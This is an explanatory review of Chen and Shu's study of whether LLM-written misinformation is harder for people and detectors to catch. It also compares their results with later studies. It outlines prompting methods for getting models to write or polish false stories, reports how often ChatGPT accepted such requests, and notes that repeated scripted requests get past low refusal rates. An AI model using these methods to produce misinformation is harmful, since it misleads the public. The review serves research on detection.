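# Chen and Shu's paper "Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?"

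## The question, the taxonomy and the seven ways of generating misinformation

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, ask whether misinformation written by a large language model is harder to detect than the same claim written by a person. They answer that it can be, for both human readers and automatic detectors.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the most important one in the paper. Misinformation here means false or misleading text, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Many writers call the deliberate kind disinformation, but Chen and Shu use one term for both and record intent separately in their taxonomy.

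Canyu Chen and Kai Shu, who were computer scientists at the Illinois Institute of Technology when they wrote the paper, begin with the broader question of whether machine-written misinformation will do more harm than human-written misinformation. They acknowledge that harm has many aspects and that several disciplines have a stake in studying it, so they focus on one aspect that computer scientists can measure, how hard the text is to detect. They ask how people can use LLMs to produce misinformation, whether humans can detect it, and whether detectors (programs that label a text factual or nonfactual) can. Their answer to the first of these three questions is mostly a classification, which supplies the material for the two experiments.

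### Two different detection problems

Chen and Shu study misinformation detection, which means judging whether a text is factual or nonfactual, whoever wrote it. The title is easy to misread because most people take "detecting" LLM text to mean machine-text detection, which is judging whether a machine wrote a text. A teacher does this when checking whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay.

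Suppose a local newspaper has an LLM write up last night's council vote, and the report gets every name and figure right. A resident, without AI help, writes a post falsely claiming that the council voted to put sedatives in the tap water. A perfect machine-text detector would flag the report and pass the post, while a perfect misinformation detector would do the reverse. Both would flag a false story written by a machine, but for unrelated reasons.

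A better machine-text detector would not answer Chen and Shu's question, since plenty of people use LLMs to write things that are true. The human readers in the experiment never had to guess who wrote anything. Chen and Shu's related work also separates detecting misinformation from detecting machine-written text. The website for their survey *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (2024) lists a separate survey on authorship, where recognising LLM-written text is one of four problems, alongside such tasks as working out which person wrote an anonymous text.

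### From preprint to conference paper

Chen and Shu posted *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* as a preprint in September 2023. Three workshops at that year's NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted it. It won an award for didactic papers at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on how large models fail. Chen and Shu also gave it as a talk at a workshop on machine learning and regulation, and the third workshop was on instruction tuning (training models to follow instructions). They published the final version in 2024 in the proceedings of ICLR, another of the field's main conferences.

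An early version of the study used only ChatGPT to write the misinformation, and its list of limitations named Llama 2, a model family that Meta lets anyone download, as a next test. The final version added three sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna, another downloadable family. The output of all seven models makes up the paper's dataset, LLMFake. Chen and Shu released the ChatGPT-written texts and the code for the detection tests but, to avoid misuse, withheld the code that generates misinformation.

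### The taxonomy

Chen and Shu sort LLM-generated misinformation along five dimensions: types, domains, errors, sources and intents. A single text gets a place on each.

The types are fake news, rumours, conspiracy theories, clickbait, misleading claims and cherry-picking. Clickbait is a headline that exaggerates what is in the article. Cherry-picking means choosing only the facts that support a conclusion, as when someone cites the one cold month of a hot year to argue that the climate is not warming.

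Domains are subjects: healthcare, science, politics, finance, law, education, social media and the environment. Social media fits poorly because it is more a place where people post than a subject, so a fake cancer cure on Facebook belongs to both healthcare and social media.

The errors dimension records what is wrong with the text, and Chen and Shu name six possibilities. They illustrate two of them with generated examples. For "unsubstantiated content", ChatGPT wrote that the US Department of Agriculture had secretly approved slaughterhouses for horse meat, and hinted at collusion with lobbyists without offering any evidence. For "total fabrication", it wrote that Barack Obama was assembling a team of former intelligence operatives to take over the government. For the other four they point to earlier literature, and the names are plain enough with an example each:

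- outdated information: last year's tax threshold, presented as the current one
- description ambiguity: wording so loose that readers take away the wrong meaning
- incomplete fact: a drug's cure rate without its death rate
- false context: a real quotation moved to an occasion on which nobody said it

The two illustrated errors are so similar that few readers would notice if their labels were swapped. The horse-meat text describes made-up secret permits, and the Obama text cites anonymous sources that nobody can check.

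In the taxonomy, a source is the process that produced the misinformation, and there are three. Hallucination is nonfactual content that a model produces without anyone asking for it. Chen and Shu attribute it to the way LLMs generate each word from the words before it, and to their lack of up-to-date information. In arbitrary generation, a malicious user asks for misinformation and leaves most or all of the content to the model. In controllable generation, the user supplies a passage or claim and has the model work on it. The taxonomy classes hallucination as unintentional and the other two sources as intentional.

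So anyone who knows the source of a text already knows its intent, and the intent dimension adds no information. Chen and Shu include it because hallucination can occur in anything a model writes, so people with no bad purpose can end up with false text. That is true, but it also makes the sources harder to tell apart. Hallucination can occur in deliberate misinformation too, since a model asked to expand one lie will invent further details that the user didn't request.

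### Some hard cases

Some awkward cases fit the taxonomy easily. One of Chen and Shu's examples is a news article on gardening and mental health that ChatGPT wrote when asked only for a piece of news. It reports an invented three-year study of over 2,000 participants at the "Garden Research Institute" and quotes a lead researcher, Dr. Emily Stevens. If a user believed the article and printed it in a community newsletter, nobody would have tried to deceive anyone, and "hallucination, unintentional" would be the right description.

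The owner of an ad-funded website might send the same innocent request a thousand times and publish all the stories, knowing they are made up. Chen and Shu's table would still classify these articles as unintentional, because it assigns intent according to the method used to generate them.

The opposite error, classing unintentional misinformation as intentional, is probably more common. Someone who believes a false story about horse meat might draft a post about it and ask a chatbot to tidy the prose. The table classes this as intentional because it is controllable generation, even though the writer doesn't know that anything in the post is false. Both errors arise because the taxonomy assigns intent to a technique rather than to the person using it. They matter little here, since nothing that Chen and Shu measure depends on the intent label.

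A scheme that classifies misinformation only by the user's intent leaves out third parties who tamper with the model. The project's website also lists *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, a later preprint on what it calls an editing attack, in which someone secretly alters the knowledge stored in a model to plant misinformation. A user who then asks an honest question gets a false answer, though only the attacker meant harm.

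Cherry-picking poses a different problem for the framework, because every sentence in a cherry-picked article may be true. The taxonomy covers this, with "cherry-picking" as a type and "incomplete fact" as an error, but the detection task offers only two labels, and a careful reader who checks each sentence has good grounds to choose "factual". To get the intended answer, the reader would have to judge the article's overall impression. Chen and Shu do not discuss this problem. It comes up less than it might, because cherry-picking is not among the types they request when they ask a model for a specific kind of misinformation.

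The gardening article has the reverse structure. Its gist, that gardening is good for people's mood, may well be right, but the institute, the researcher and the figures are made up. Chen and Shu count the article as misinformation because of those details. A reader who marks it "factual" may only be agreeing with the gist, and it is not obvious that this reader has been fooled about anything important. Any score on items like this mixes agreement with the gist and belief in the made-up details.

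When Chen and Shu asked for misinformation on no particular subject, ChatGPT wrote an article praising a diet of burgers and fries and claiming that their preservatives turn the body into a fortress against germs. The article ended with a note that it was purely for entertainment and gave no reliable health advice. Another example announces that muffins cure all diseases, citing a "Dr. Carb Lover". Both are false and fairly obviously jokes, but the taxonomy has no category for satire, so it includes them with the other misinformation.

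### The seven methods

Chen and Shu group seven methods of generation under the three sources. One belongs to hallucination, two to arbitrary generation and four to controllable generation.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated news generation | A request for a news story | A story with invented names, dates, figures and quotations | An ordinary user who does not realise that the model lacks current information |
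| Totally arbitrary generation | An open request for misinformation | A falsehood on a subject of the model's choosing | A malicious user who does not mind which falsehood |
| Partially arbitrary generation | The same request, with a domain and a type | For example, fake news about health or a political rumour | A malicious user with a field in mind |
| Paraphrase generation | A misleading passage | The same content in other words | Someone hiding who wrote the original |
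| Rewriting generation | A misleading passage and a request for a calm, convincing style | A more persuasive version of the passage | Someone who wants readers and detectors to miss it |
| Open-ended generation | One misleading sentence | A full news article built around it | Someone who has a claim and needs a story |
| Information manipulation | A true passage and a kind of error to introduce | A false or misleading version | Someone who wants to turn an accurate report against itself |

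In the paraphrase, rewriting and open-ended methods, a person has usually already made the false claim, and the LLM rewords or expands it. "LLM-generated" then refers to the wording of the text, not the source of the claim. Chen and Shu rely on this in their main comparison, which assumes that these three methods change the style of a false story but keep its meaning.

Chen and Shu apply all four controllable methods to one of their examples, which makes the differences easy to see. The human-written original is a conspiracy story that states as fact that Obama has decided to spend his retirement planning a coup against his own government. It is full of specific details, including secret tunnels under Washington and soldiers in yellow Humvees, and it ends with older Trump supporters being the first to go into mass graves.

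The paraphrase keeps nearly all of this but loses the bluntness. In it, Obama has "allegedly been rumored to be involved" in a conspiracy, and the Trump supporters are only potentially the first targets. In their instruction for this method, Chen and Shu ask for the same content and don't mention caution, so ChatGPT added the hedges itself.

The rewritten version goes further in the same direction. It says Obama has undertaken "strategic efforts which have raised concerns among certain factions" and calls the coup a "hypothetical goal". The original is a rant at "patriots". The rewritten version keeps the tunnels and the Humvees but reads like a cautious briefing note.

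In open-ended generation, ChatGPT received only the opening sentence, so its article leaves out the tunnels and the Humvees. It wrote a breaking-news report with invented reactions from a disbelieving nation, officials looking into the claims, and supporters and critics. It also wrote several times that nobody has produced proof and that readers should stay sceptical.

For information manipulation, Chen and Shu reversed the claim and gave ChatGPT a true sentence, that Obama does not plan to spend his retirement on a coup. The output opens with "Contrary to recent reports" and presents the coup as a discovery, with leaked documents and a plan to make Obama supreme ruler. It is much closer in spirit to the human conspiracy story than the rewritten version is, although the prompt did not include the human story.

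The remaining three methods do not take a claim as input, so the claim cannot be traced through them. In the closest example, ChatGPT was asked for a political rumour and wrote that world leaders had signed a secret pact to set up a global dictatorship.

### What ChatGPT refused

Chen and Shu also tried each method on ChatGPT 100 times and counted the attempts it did not refuse. It refused nearly all direct requests for misinformation, allowing 5% when the request left the subject open and 9% when it named a domain and a type. It never refused to restate, restyle or expand a false text, or to write an undirected news story. Chen and Shu suggest that the successful requests got through because they contain no alarming words. Information manipulation does not fit that explanation, because its request uses the word "misinformation" and still succeeded 87% of the time, which surprised them.

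Each score is the percentage of requests that ChatGPT accepted, whatever it then wrote. A score of 100% for hallucinated news therefore means that ChatGPT wrote a news story whenever someone asked for one. Chen and Shu call this an "unintentional jailbreak", which is a stretch, because a jailbreak gets round a model's safeguards and there were none here. The low scores also indicate less protection than they seem to. At a rate of 5%, the 100 totally arbitrary items that went to the human readers would take about 2,000 requests, which would be tedious by hand but easy with a script. A model could refuse to paraphrase a false passage only if it first detected that the passage was false, which is itself misinformation detection.

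These figures are for one model as it stood in 2023, so they don't show how often current models refuse. Even if one company's model refuses, people can use another. *Breaking Bad*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that Gab AI, a service with very little content moderation, produced persuasive COVID-19 misinformation.

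## The same-meaning comparison and the test with human readers

A machine-written false story might fool more people than a human-written one because its claim is more believable. For example, an invented study about gardening is easier to believe than a story about a secret coup by Barack Obama, whoever writes it. To rule this out, Chen and Shu have language models restate false stories that people wrote, then check whether readers and detectors miss more of the restated versions. If both versions make the same claim, any difference must come from the style. The paper's main finding depends on this same-meaning comparison.

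### The dataset

The human-written stories come from three existing collections. Chen and Shu used all 270 false stories in Politifact, which covers politics, and sampled about a tenth from each of the other two, which gave them 231 entertainment stories from Gossipcop and 86 items of COVID-19 misinformation from CoAID. Each of the seven models produced a paraphrase, a rewritten version and an open-ended version of all 587, for a total of 12,327 texts. The other four methods, for which they used only ChatGPT, add 1,270 more, so LLMFake has about 13,600 texts, minus some void outputs.

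Chen and Shu deliberately included no true stories among these texts, because they wanted to compare two kinds of false story. Politifact also contains 145 factual stories, but they used those only as source material for information manipulation.

The ChatGPT files that Chen and Shu released list each human-written story in the same row as its machine-written version, so anyone can compare the two. Withholding the generation code probably offers little protection, since the paper prints the prompts.

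### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

Chen and Shu offer two kinds of evidence that the ChatGPT-written stories keep the meaning of the human-written ones. They give examples, and they compare the stories' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. When they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them, the points for the two groups mostly overlapped.

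The overlap between the two clouds of points is weak evidence that the rewrites keep the original meaning. It shows that the two collections cover the same subjects, but not that each story matches its own rewrite. The plot would look identical if each story were paired with the rewrite of a different one. The distance between each story and its own rewrite would be a better test, but Chen and Shu don't report it.

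Even that might miss the changes that matter here. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) says that text encoders give high similarity scores to a sentence and its negation, and that hedging has been studied even less. Most of the general-purpose embedding models tested in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed a simple example involving negation. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) reports many large shifts in sentiment in paraphrased fake news that still scored high on a standard similarity measure.

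ChatGPT added hedging to the Obama story. The original says that a population reduction plan "will go into effect", while the rewritten version says that "speculations about a potential population reduction plan could result in alarming consequences". The original statement is false, but the rewritten one is close to true, because people did speculate about such things. A reader who labels the rewritten version factual may have understood it correctly.

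The horse-meat story shifts in the other direction. Its headline says the US Department of Agriculture has approved the slaughterhouses, but the body says only that plants in New Mexico, Missouri and Iowa "are expected to be approved". ChatGPT's rewrite omits the three states and the uncertainty, saying that the department has "recently granted approval to several" facilities. It also omits the joke about training your taste buds, which is a change of style rather than meaning.

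Open-ended generation fits the premise that both versions mean the same thing worst. Given one sentence about horse meat, ChatGPT wrote an article describing months of consultations, rules against drug residues, compliance with the Humane Slaughter Act and a response to critics. The article shares little with the original beyond its central claim. A reader who finds it more convincing may be responding to the new content, so crediting the style alone seems hard to justify.

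### Labels that nobody checked

Chen and Shu count every text in LLMFake as false because of how they produced it, and they describe no fact-check of the output. For paraphrases this is mostly safe, since a faithful restatement of a false story is false, but models don't always follow the prompt. In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (2025), Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet supporting the claim that boiled garlic cures COVID-19. Three tweets supported it, but the fourth said that garlic is not a cure and told readers to stick to science. If texts were labeled by how they were produced, that tweet would count as misinformation, and a reader who correctly called it factual would be marked wrong.

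The risk is greater when nobody gives the model a false claim to start from. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, asked four language models to write misleading narratives about recent events, and kept those that one of the four, GPT-4o-mini, rated as credible and worth sharing. Two people then audited 150 of the 8,201 texts that passed. They judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The annotators often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, and their agreement across the four categories was only 0.151, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. However, they agreed completely on which texts were problematic.

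That result does not apply directly to LLMFake. Selecting for credibility probably removed the least believable inventions, and Chen and Shu's three same-meaning methods all start from stories already labelled false. The audit is most relevant to hallucinated news, because nobody checked how much of those articles was false beyond the invented names and figures.

### Ten readers and 650 false stories

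For the human test, Chen and Shu recruited ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They did not require experience, because they wanted the impressions of the general public. Each worker read news items in shuffled order and labelled each one "factual" or "nonfactual" from the text alone. The human-written items all came from Politifact, and ChatGPT wrote the rest.

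The measure is the success rate, the share of false items that a reader labels nonfactual. The p-value in the last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if readers were equally good at detecting both kinds of story.

| Kind of story | Stories per reader | Average success rate | p-value, compared with human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100 | 40.7% | |
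| Paraphrase | 50 | 38.4% | 0.24 |
| Rewriting | 50 | 24.2% | 0.00009 |
| Open-ended | 50 | 21.4% | 0.000001 |
| Information manipulation | 100 | 34.3% | 0.09 |
| Partially arbitrary | 100 | 33.2% | 0.02 |
| Totally arbitrary | 100 | 21.8% | 0.00001 |
| Hallucinated news | 100 | 9.6% | 0.0000008 |

Only the paraphrase, rewriting and open-ended rows belong to the same-meaning comparison. The 9.6% for hallucinated news, the most striking number in the table, is not evidence about style, because those articles make different and much milder claims than the Politifact stories.

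The p-values come from a paired t-test, which compares each reader's success rates on the two kinds of story. This is sensible because the readers differed a lot. On human-written stories, one caught 56% and another 29%. For rewriting, the ten differences (each reader's success rate on human-written stories minus the rate on rewritten ones) are 19, 18, 18, 11, 22, 17, 19, 18, 26 and −3 points, so only one reader did better on the rewritten stories. The differences have a mean of 16.5 and a standard deviation of 7.8. Dividing 7.8 by the square root of ten gives a standard error of about 2.47, and dividing 16.5 by that gives t ≈ 6.7. With ten readers, this corresponds to p ≈ 0.00009.

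The same calculation for paraphrases gives a mean difference of 2.3 points (t ≈ 1.3, p = 0.24), which is not significant. Four of the ten readers did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, so even with this small sample, a large effect is unlikely, at least for these stories.

So having a machine reword a false story made little or no difference to these readers. Their success rate fell only with rewriting and open-ended generation. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to make the passage "more convincing", and the full prompt for open-ended generation specifies a "serious and convincing" style. These two methods also change the content most, and the human test doesn't show whether the fall came from the instructions or the changes in content. The test also didn't include text written by a person with the same instructions,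 so it doesn't show whether a competent human editor would have lowered the success rate as much.

### Which stories the readers saw

The t-test treats the ten readers as the sample, so it tests whether other readers would show the same drop on these stories, but not whether the drop would appear with other stories. This limit matters more than usual because the readers did not see matched pairs. Chen and Shu drew the 50 rewritten stories at random to avoid showing people the same story twice, so these were not necessarily versions of the 100 human-written ones. They might by chance have drawn 50 stories that were easier to believe in any wording.

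The difference for rewriting probably holds for Politifact stories in general, though the p-value of 0.00009 makes it look far more certain than it is. Chance in the choice of stories would matter most if all ten readers agreed about every story. Even then, by a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.8 points, and the observed difference of 16.5 points is a little more than twice that.

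The workload is another worry, since the item counts add up to 650 stories per reader. At around 300 words each, that is nearly 200,000 words, and Chen and Shu mention no attention checks. The shuffled order spreads tiredness evenly across the methods. But tired readers skim, and skimming may well make them rely more on tone, which would enlarge the effect Chen and Shu were measuring.

Readers labelled only 21.8% of the items from totally arbitrary generation nonfactual, although that method produced the article praising a diet of burgers and fries and another recommending boiled garlic water as an instant cure for COVID-19. They may have believed the rest, or they may have been clicking "factual" most of the time without reading closely.

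### The missing true stories

All 650 stories were false, so someone who answered "nonfactual" every time would have scored 100%. The success rate therefore reflects both how well readers can tell true from false and how willing they are to call anything false. Separating the two requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of true items that readers wrongly label nonfactual. The test could not measure this because it included no true items.

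Using the same ten readers throughout solves part of this problem. A generally trusting reader lowers the score for every kind of story, so that effect cancels out in the comparison. But trust that depends on style doesn't cancel out. People may believe calm, well-edited prose more often, whether or not it is true.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two things apart with a quantity called d′ (d-prime). To compute it, they convert the success rate and the false-alarm rate to z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve, and subtract the second from the first. A d′ of zero means no ability at all. Suppose that readers had also seen true stories, and had called 20% of the plainly written ones false but only 9.6% of the polished ones:

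- Plain style: a success rate of 40.7% (z = −0.24) and a false-alarm rate of 20% (z = −0.84) give d′ = 0.60.
- Polished style: a success rate of 24.2% (z = −0.70) and a false-alarm rate of 9.6% (z = −1.30) give d′ = 0.60.

In this case, readers would tell true from false equally well in both styles but trust the polished one more. If the false-alarm rate had instead stayed at 20%, d′ for the polished style would drop to 0.14, meaning readers could barely tell true from false in that style. The published results are consistent with both possibilities.

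Chen and Shu conclude that for machine-written misinformation, "its factuality is harder to determine for normal people". Their data can't support that claim about telling true from false, but they do support the narrower claim that readers accept more of the rewritten false stories as true. Readers may simply trust polished prose more, including when it is true. That wouldn't help someone who believes a false cancer cure, but it would change the remedy. Warning people about polished prose makes sense if they can no longer tell true from false, but if they merely trust it more, the warning would also lead them to disbelieve some true news.

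### Later studies that include true stories

Later experiments with human readers do include true items, although none of them repeats the same-meaning comparison.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, ran a competition at Penn State University in which 110 people used language models to create 252 fake stories. Another 84 people each judged nine of these stories and nine real ones that the organisers had chosen for being unusual. The judges caught about 60% of the fakes, far more than the Mechanical Turk workers did, but they knew they were looking for fakes and also called a lot of real news fake. GPT-4o correctly identified about 68% more of the real stories than people did. Even if it identified all of them, people identified at most about 60%, so their false-alarm rate must have been at least 40%.

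Nearly half of the competition's stories came from expanding a false statement, which is almost the same method as open-ended generation. People judged the text-only stories of this kind correctly 66% of the time, against 21.4% in Chen and Shu's test. Because the methods are so similar, the large gap suggests that success rates depend heavily on what readers expect to find. People did worst on stories whose creators had revised the machine's text by hand, catching 38%, though the percentages imply that there were only 13 of these. Wang and colleagues had no human-written fakes for comparison.

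In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) had GPT-4o turn ten true articles from South African outlets into false versions with the same tone and length. Their 89 participants rated all twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The published deviations from the ideal scores imply an average rating of 3.38 for the fake articles and 3.26 for the true ones, so readers found the fakes slightly more credible on average.

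This study also shows that a score on false items alone can mislead. The 56 South Africans gave higher ratings to everything than the 33 other participants, 3.45 on average against 3.04, so they did worse on the fakes and better on the true articles. Neither group could tell the two kinds of article apart, but the fakes alone would make South Africans look worse at spotting false news about their own country.

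Three 2026 papers by Loth, Kappes and Pahl should count as one body of data rather than as replications. *Can Humans Tell?*, from April, reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, and *Interrupting the Chain*, from August, reports 2,438 judgments from 504 participants. Both used JudgeGPT, a website where people rate short news texts on two sliders, one for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake. Both also cite the same archived dataset, so they almost certainly share participants. *Eroding the Truth-Default*, from January, describes an earlier snapshot of 918 judgments from the same platform. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) confirms that these are companion publications using one apparatus.

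Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The April paper gives a minimum of five texts per participant. With 1,054 participants, that would require at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the number it reports. It also reports that people who are more familiar with fake news judge more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35 for spotting machine authorship. In the August paper, familiarity is associated with more suspicion but hardly any more accuracy.

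The August figures are still the most useful for this question because they separate true from false machine-written texts. Participants correctly judged 75.1% of the fake texts and 65.8% of the true ones, so their false-alarm rate was 34.2% and their d′ was about 1.1. They could tell true machine-written news from false to a fair degree, and if anything they were too suspicious. It is unclear whether they would have done better with human-written news, since about 98% of the texts in the April study were machine-written.

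Loth and colleagues also found that people's accuracy in detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten texts to 60.9% over texts 21 to 30. They call this trend exploratory because it doesn't account for participants who dropped out. Chen and Shu's ten readers each had 620 more stories to judge after their first 30.

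## The test with detectors and the results that point the other way

Chen and Shu repeated the same-meaning comparison with language models in place of the ten readers. They used zero-shot detectors, asking a general-purpose model whether a text was misinformation without first training the model on labelled examples. The usual alternative in 2023 was a trained detector, a smaller model such as BERT trained on thousands of stories labelled true or false.

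Chen and Shu had two reasons for thinking trained detectors impractical. The first is that training needs labels, and people who miss most machine-written misinformation can't label it reliably. This reason is weak, because Chen and Shu labelled LLMFake by how they had produced each text, and someone training a detector could do the same. The second is that anyone with an LLM can produce false text on any subject and in any format, so a classifier trained on old examples soon becomes outdated. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason some support. In its tests, zero-shot GPT-3.5 kept an accuracy of 68–72% on news from before and after its training cut-off, while trained detectors got worse.

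Chen and Shu tested GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4, and the two smaller Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ran each model with two prompts, one for a verdict alone and one for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, which made eight detectors. Each detector judged the human-written stories from all three collections and the paraphrased, rewritten and open-ended versions by all seven generators. As in the human test, there were no true stories, so the only measure is the success rate.

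### What the detectors missed

These are GPT-4's success rates on the human-written stories and on ChatGPT's versions of them. GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced it.

| Stories | GPT-4's prompt | Human-written | Paraphrase | Rewriting | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact (politics) | Verdict only | 48.6% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Politifact | Reasoning first | 62.6% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 41.6% |
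| Gossipcop (entertainment) | Verdict only | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Gossipcop | Reasoning first | 26.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| CoAID (COVID-19) | Verdict only | 52.7% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| CoAID | Reasoning first | 81.0% | 82.2% | 73.3% | 52.7% |

On Politifact the pattern is clear, and the three methods rank in the same order as they did for the human readers. Chen and Shu add that GPT-4 can do better than people on machine-written misinformation. It scored 34.8% on rewritten stories, against the readers' 24.2%, but the two were practically level on open-ended stories, at 22.0% and 21.4%.

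The Gossipcop rows show no such pattern. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4 caught about nine of the 231 human-written stories and about twelve of the rewritten ones, so its detection rate could hardly have fallen. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the reasoning prompt it caught a quarter of the human-written stories and did about as well on the machine-written ones. Perhaps false celebrity gossip is believable in any style because it usually makes ordinary claims, such as that a couple is divorcing.

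Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4's success rate in every column. Labeling more text as misinformation would produce the same rise, so the rise doesn't show that reasoning made GPT-4 better at judging. The effect also depended on the model. Asking Llama2-13B for reasoning lowered the share of human-written Politifact stories it caught from 40.0% to 14.4%.

Paraphrasing affected the detectors more consistently than it affected people. The readers' success rate fell by a statistically insignificant 2.3 points, whereas all eight detectors did worse on ChatGPT's Politifact paraphrases, by about 8 points on average. If plain rewording barely changed how believable the stories were to people, the detectors may have relied on something other than style, possibly memory of their training data. The Politifact stories were already old in 2023, and a model trained on a story and its debunking may recognise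 the original wording more easily than a paraphrase. Chen and Shu's design can't separate this from an effect of style.

Text from the six downloadable generators was often harder to detect than ChatGPT's. GPT-4, asked only for a verdict, caught 41.7% of ChatGPT's Politifact paraphrases but between 13.4% and 24.0% of the other models'. The gap was wider on COVID-19 misinformation, where GPT-4 with reasoning caught 82.2% of ChatGPT's paraphrases and 24.0% of Llama2-13B's. It is more likely that Llama2-13B changed the claims, perhaps by softening or correcting them, than that such a small model was unusually good at deceptive style. If so, GPT-4 may have been right to accept some of them. Chen and Shu checked only ChatGPT's output for preserved meaning, so the largest drops in detection in the paper come from the texts with the least evidence that they kept the original meaning.

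### Why hallucinated news is so hard

GPT-4 caught 10% of the hallucinated news stories and GPT-3.5 caught none. A model without access to search could hardly do much better. It has no record of Dr. Emily Stevens, the invented name in the gardening article, but it has no record of most real researchers either. If it labelled every unfamiliar claim false, it would also reject most true local news and all news of events after its training ended. The remaining clues are in the text, which ChatGPT wrote to look like ordinary news.

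### What the p-values measure

Chen and Shu ran a paired t-test for each of the 63 combinations of generator, method and collection. The p-value is below 0.05 in 52 of them. Ten of the eleven exceptions are on Gossipcop, and the other is for ChatGPT's paraphrases of CoAID.

Chen and Shu don't say which values the test pairs. If each pair is one detector's success rates on the two kinds of story, with the three runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted separately, there are sixteen pairs, and the published rates give p-values close to several of those reported for ChatGPT's texts. For open-ended Gossipcop stories, this calculation gives p ≈ 0.16, and the published value is 0.164.

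If that is what they did, the p-values are too small, because three runs of one model on the same stories are not three independent detectors. When each of the eight detectors is counted once, the p-values for the three Politifact results on ChatGPT's texts all stay below 0.001. The result for rewritten CoAID stories is no longer significant. Its p-value rises from 0.008 to about 0.2, mainly because the detection rate of Llama2-7B with reasoning was 15 percentage points higher for the rewritten stories than for the originals. So the finding is solid for political stories, weaker for COVID-19 stories and absent for ChatGPT's entertainment stories.

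### Trained detectors and the authorship shortcut

In September 2023, the same month Chen and Shu posted their preprint, Su, Zhuo and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They trained ten classifiers, from five families of language model, on human-written true news, human-written fake news and fake news written by ChatGPT. They generated the ChatGPT articles by prompting it with the title and description of a fake story, a method close to Chen and Shu's open-ended generation.

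On their larger dataset, GossipCop++, the classifiers caught 98% to 100% of the machine-written fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones.

Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories. The classifiers had accepted 80% to 93% of the human-written true stories but accepted only 24% to 58% of the paraphrases. The classifier that did worst on this test, a version of RoBERTa, caught 99.9% of the machine-written fakes but also labeled 76% of the machine-paraphrased true stories fake, so to a large extent it was detecting machine-written text.

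This is because every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so a classifier that treated signs of machine authorship as signs of falsehood would never have been wrong about those articles. Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut. Su and colleagues found more evidence for it when they measured features such as punctuation, word length and emotional vocabulary. On most of these, ChatGPT's fakes differed from real news more than human-written fakes did.

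This makes the two results fairly easy to reconcile. A zero-shot detector has had no training on this task, so whatever it associates with misinformation comes from its general training, where false stories are often loud and badly written. It is therefore more likely to judge a story true if the prose is calm and tidy. A classifier trained on Su and colleagues' data has learned to associate the same prose with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT with fake stories. Both respond to style, in opposite directions, and can do so without checking whether the story is true. So whether a text is "harder to detect" depends on the detector as well as the text, and a platform could reverse the result by changing only its detector.

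An earlier experiment agrees with Chen and Shu's result but also fits this explanation. *Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared human-written and machine-written misinformation about COVID-19. According to Georgia Tech's account, the team collected more than 6,700 news reports and 5,600 social media posts, turned representative examples into prompts for GPT, and tested an existing trained detector, COVID-Twitter-BERT, on both the human-written and machine-written items. Zhou and colleagues found that existing detectors could still classify the machine-written items but did significantly worse on them. So training alone does not make a detector biased against machine text. This detector probably learned only from human-written examples, since it was an existing model in early 2023, and if so, it could not have learned the shortcut.

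### Training detectors to ignore style

Su and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was to remove the features that identified ChatGPT's fakes. On GossipCop++, this reduced the share of machine-written fakes that a basic statistical classifier caught from 96% to 87%, and raised the share of human-written fakes it caught from 47% to 54%. The classifier also accepted fewer true human-written stories (72%, down from 77%), so its overall accuracy fell. Some of the features that identify ChatGPT's writing evidently also help in judging human-written news.

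The other remedy worked much better. They added machine-paraphrased true stories to the training data, so that machine authorship no longer predicted falsehood. The ten classifiers then accepted 89% to 95% of such stories, and each caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written fakes. Unfortunately, their before-and-after comparison leaves out the machine-written fakes, so it doesn't show whether machine-written misinformation is still easier to catch once the shortcut is gone, or whether it becomes harder, as Chen and Shu would predict.

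### Adding true stories to LLMFake

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) (Sanxing Chen, not Canyu Chen) tested newer models on part of LLMFake together with true stories in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*. They asked each model to rate a story's plausibility from 1 to 10 and reported the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random true item as more plausible than a random false one. Guessing would give 50%. Without search, five models reached AUCs of 77% to 84% on the rewritten Politifact stories and 69% to 85% on the stories produced by information manipulation.

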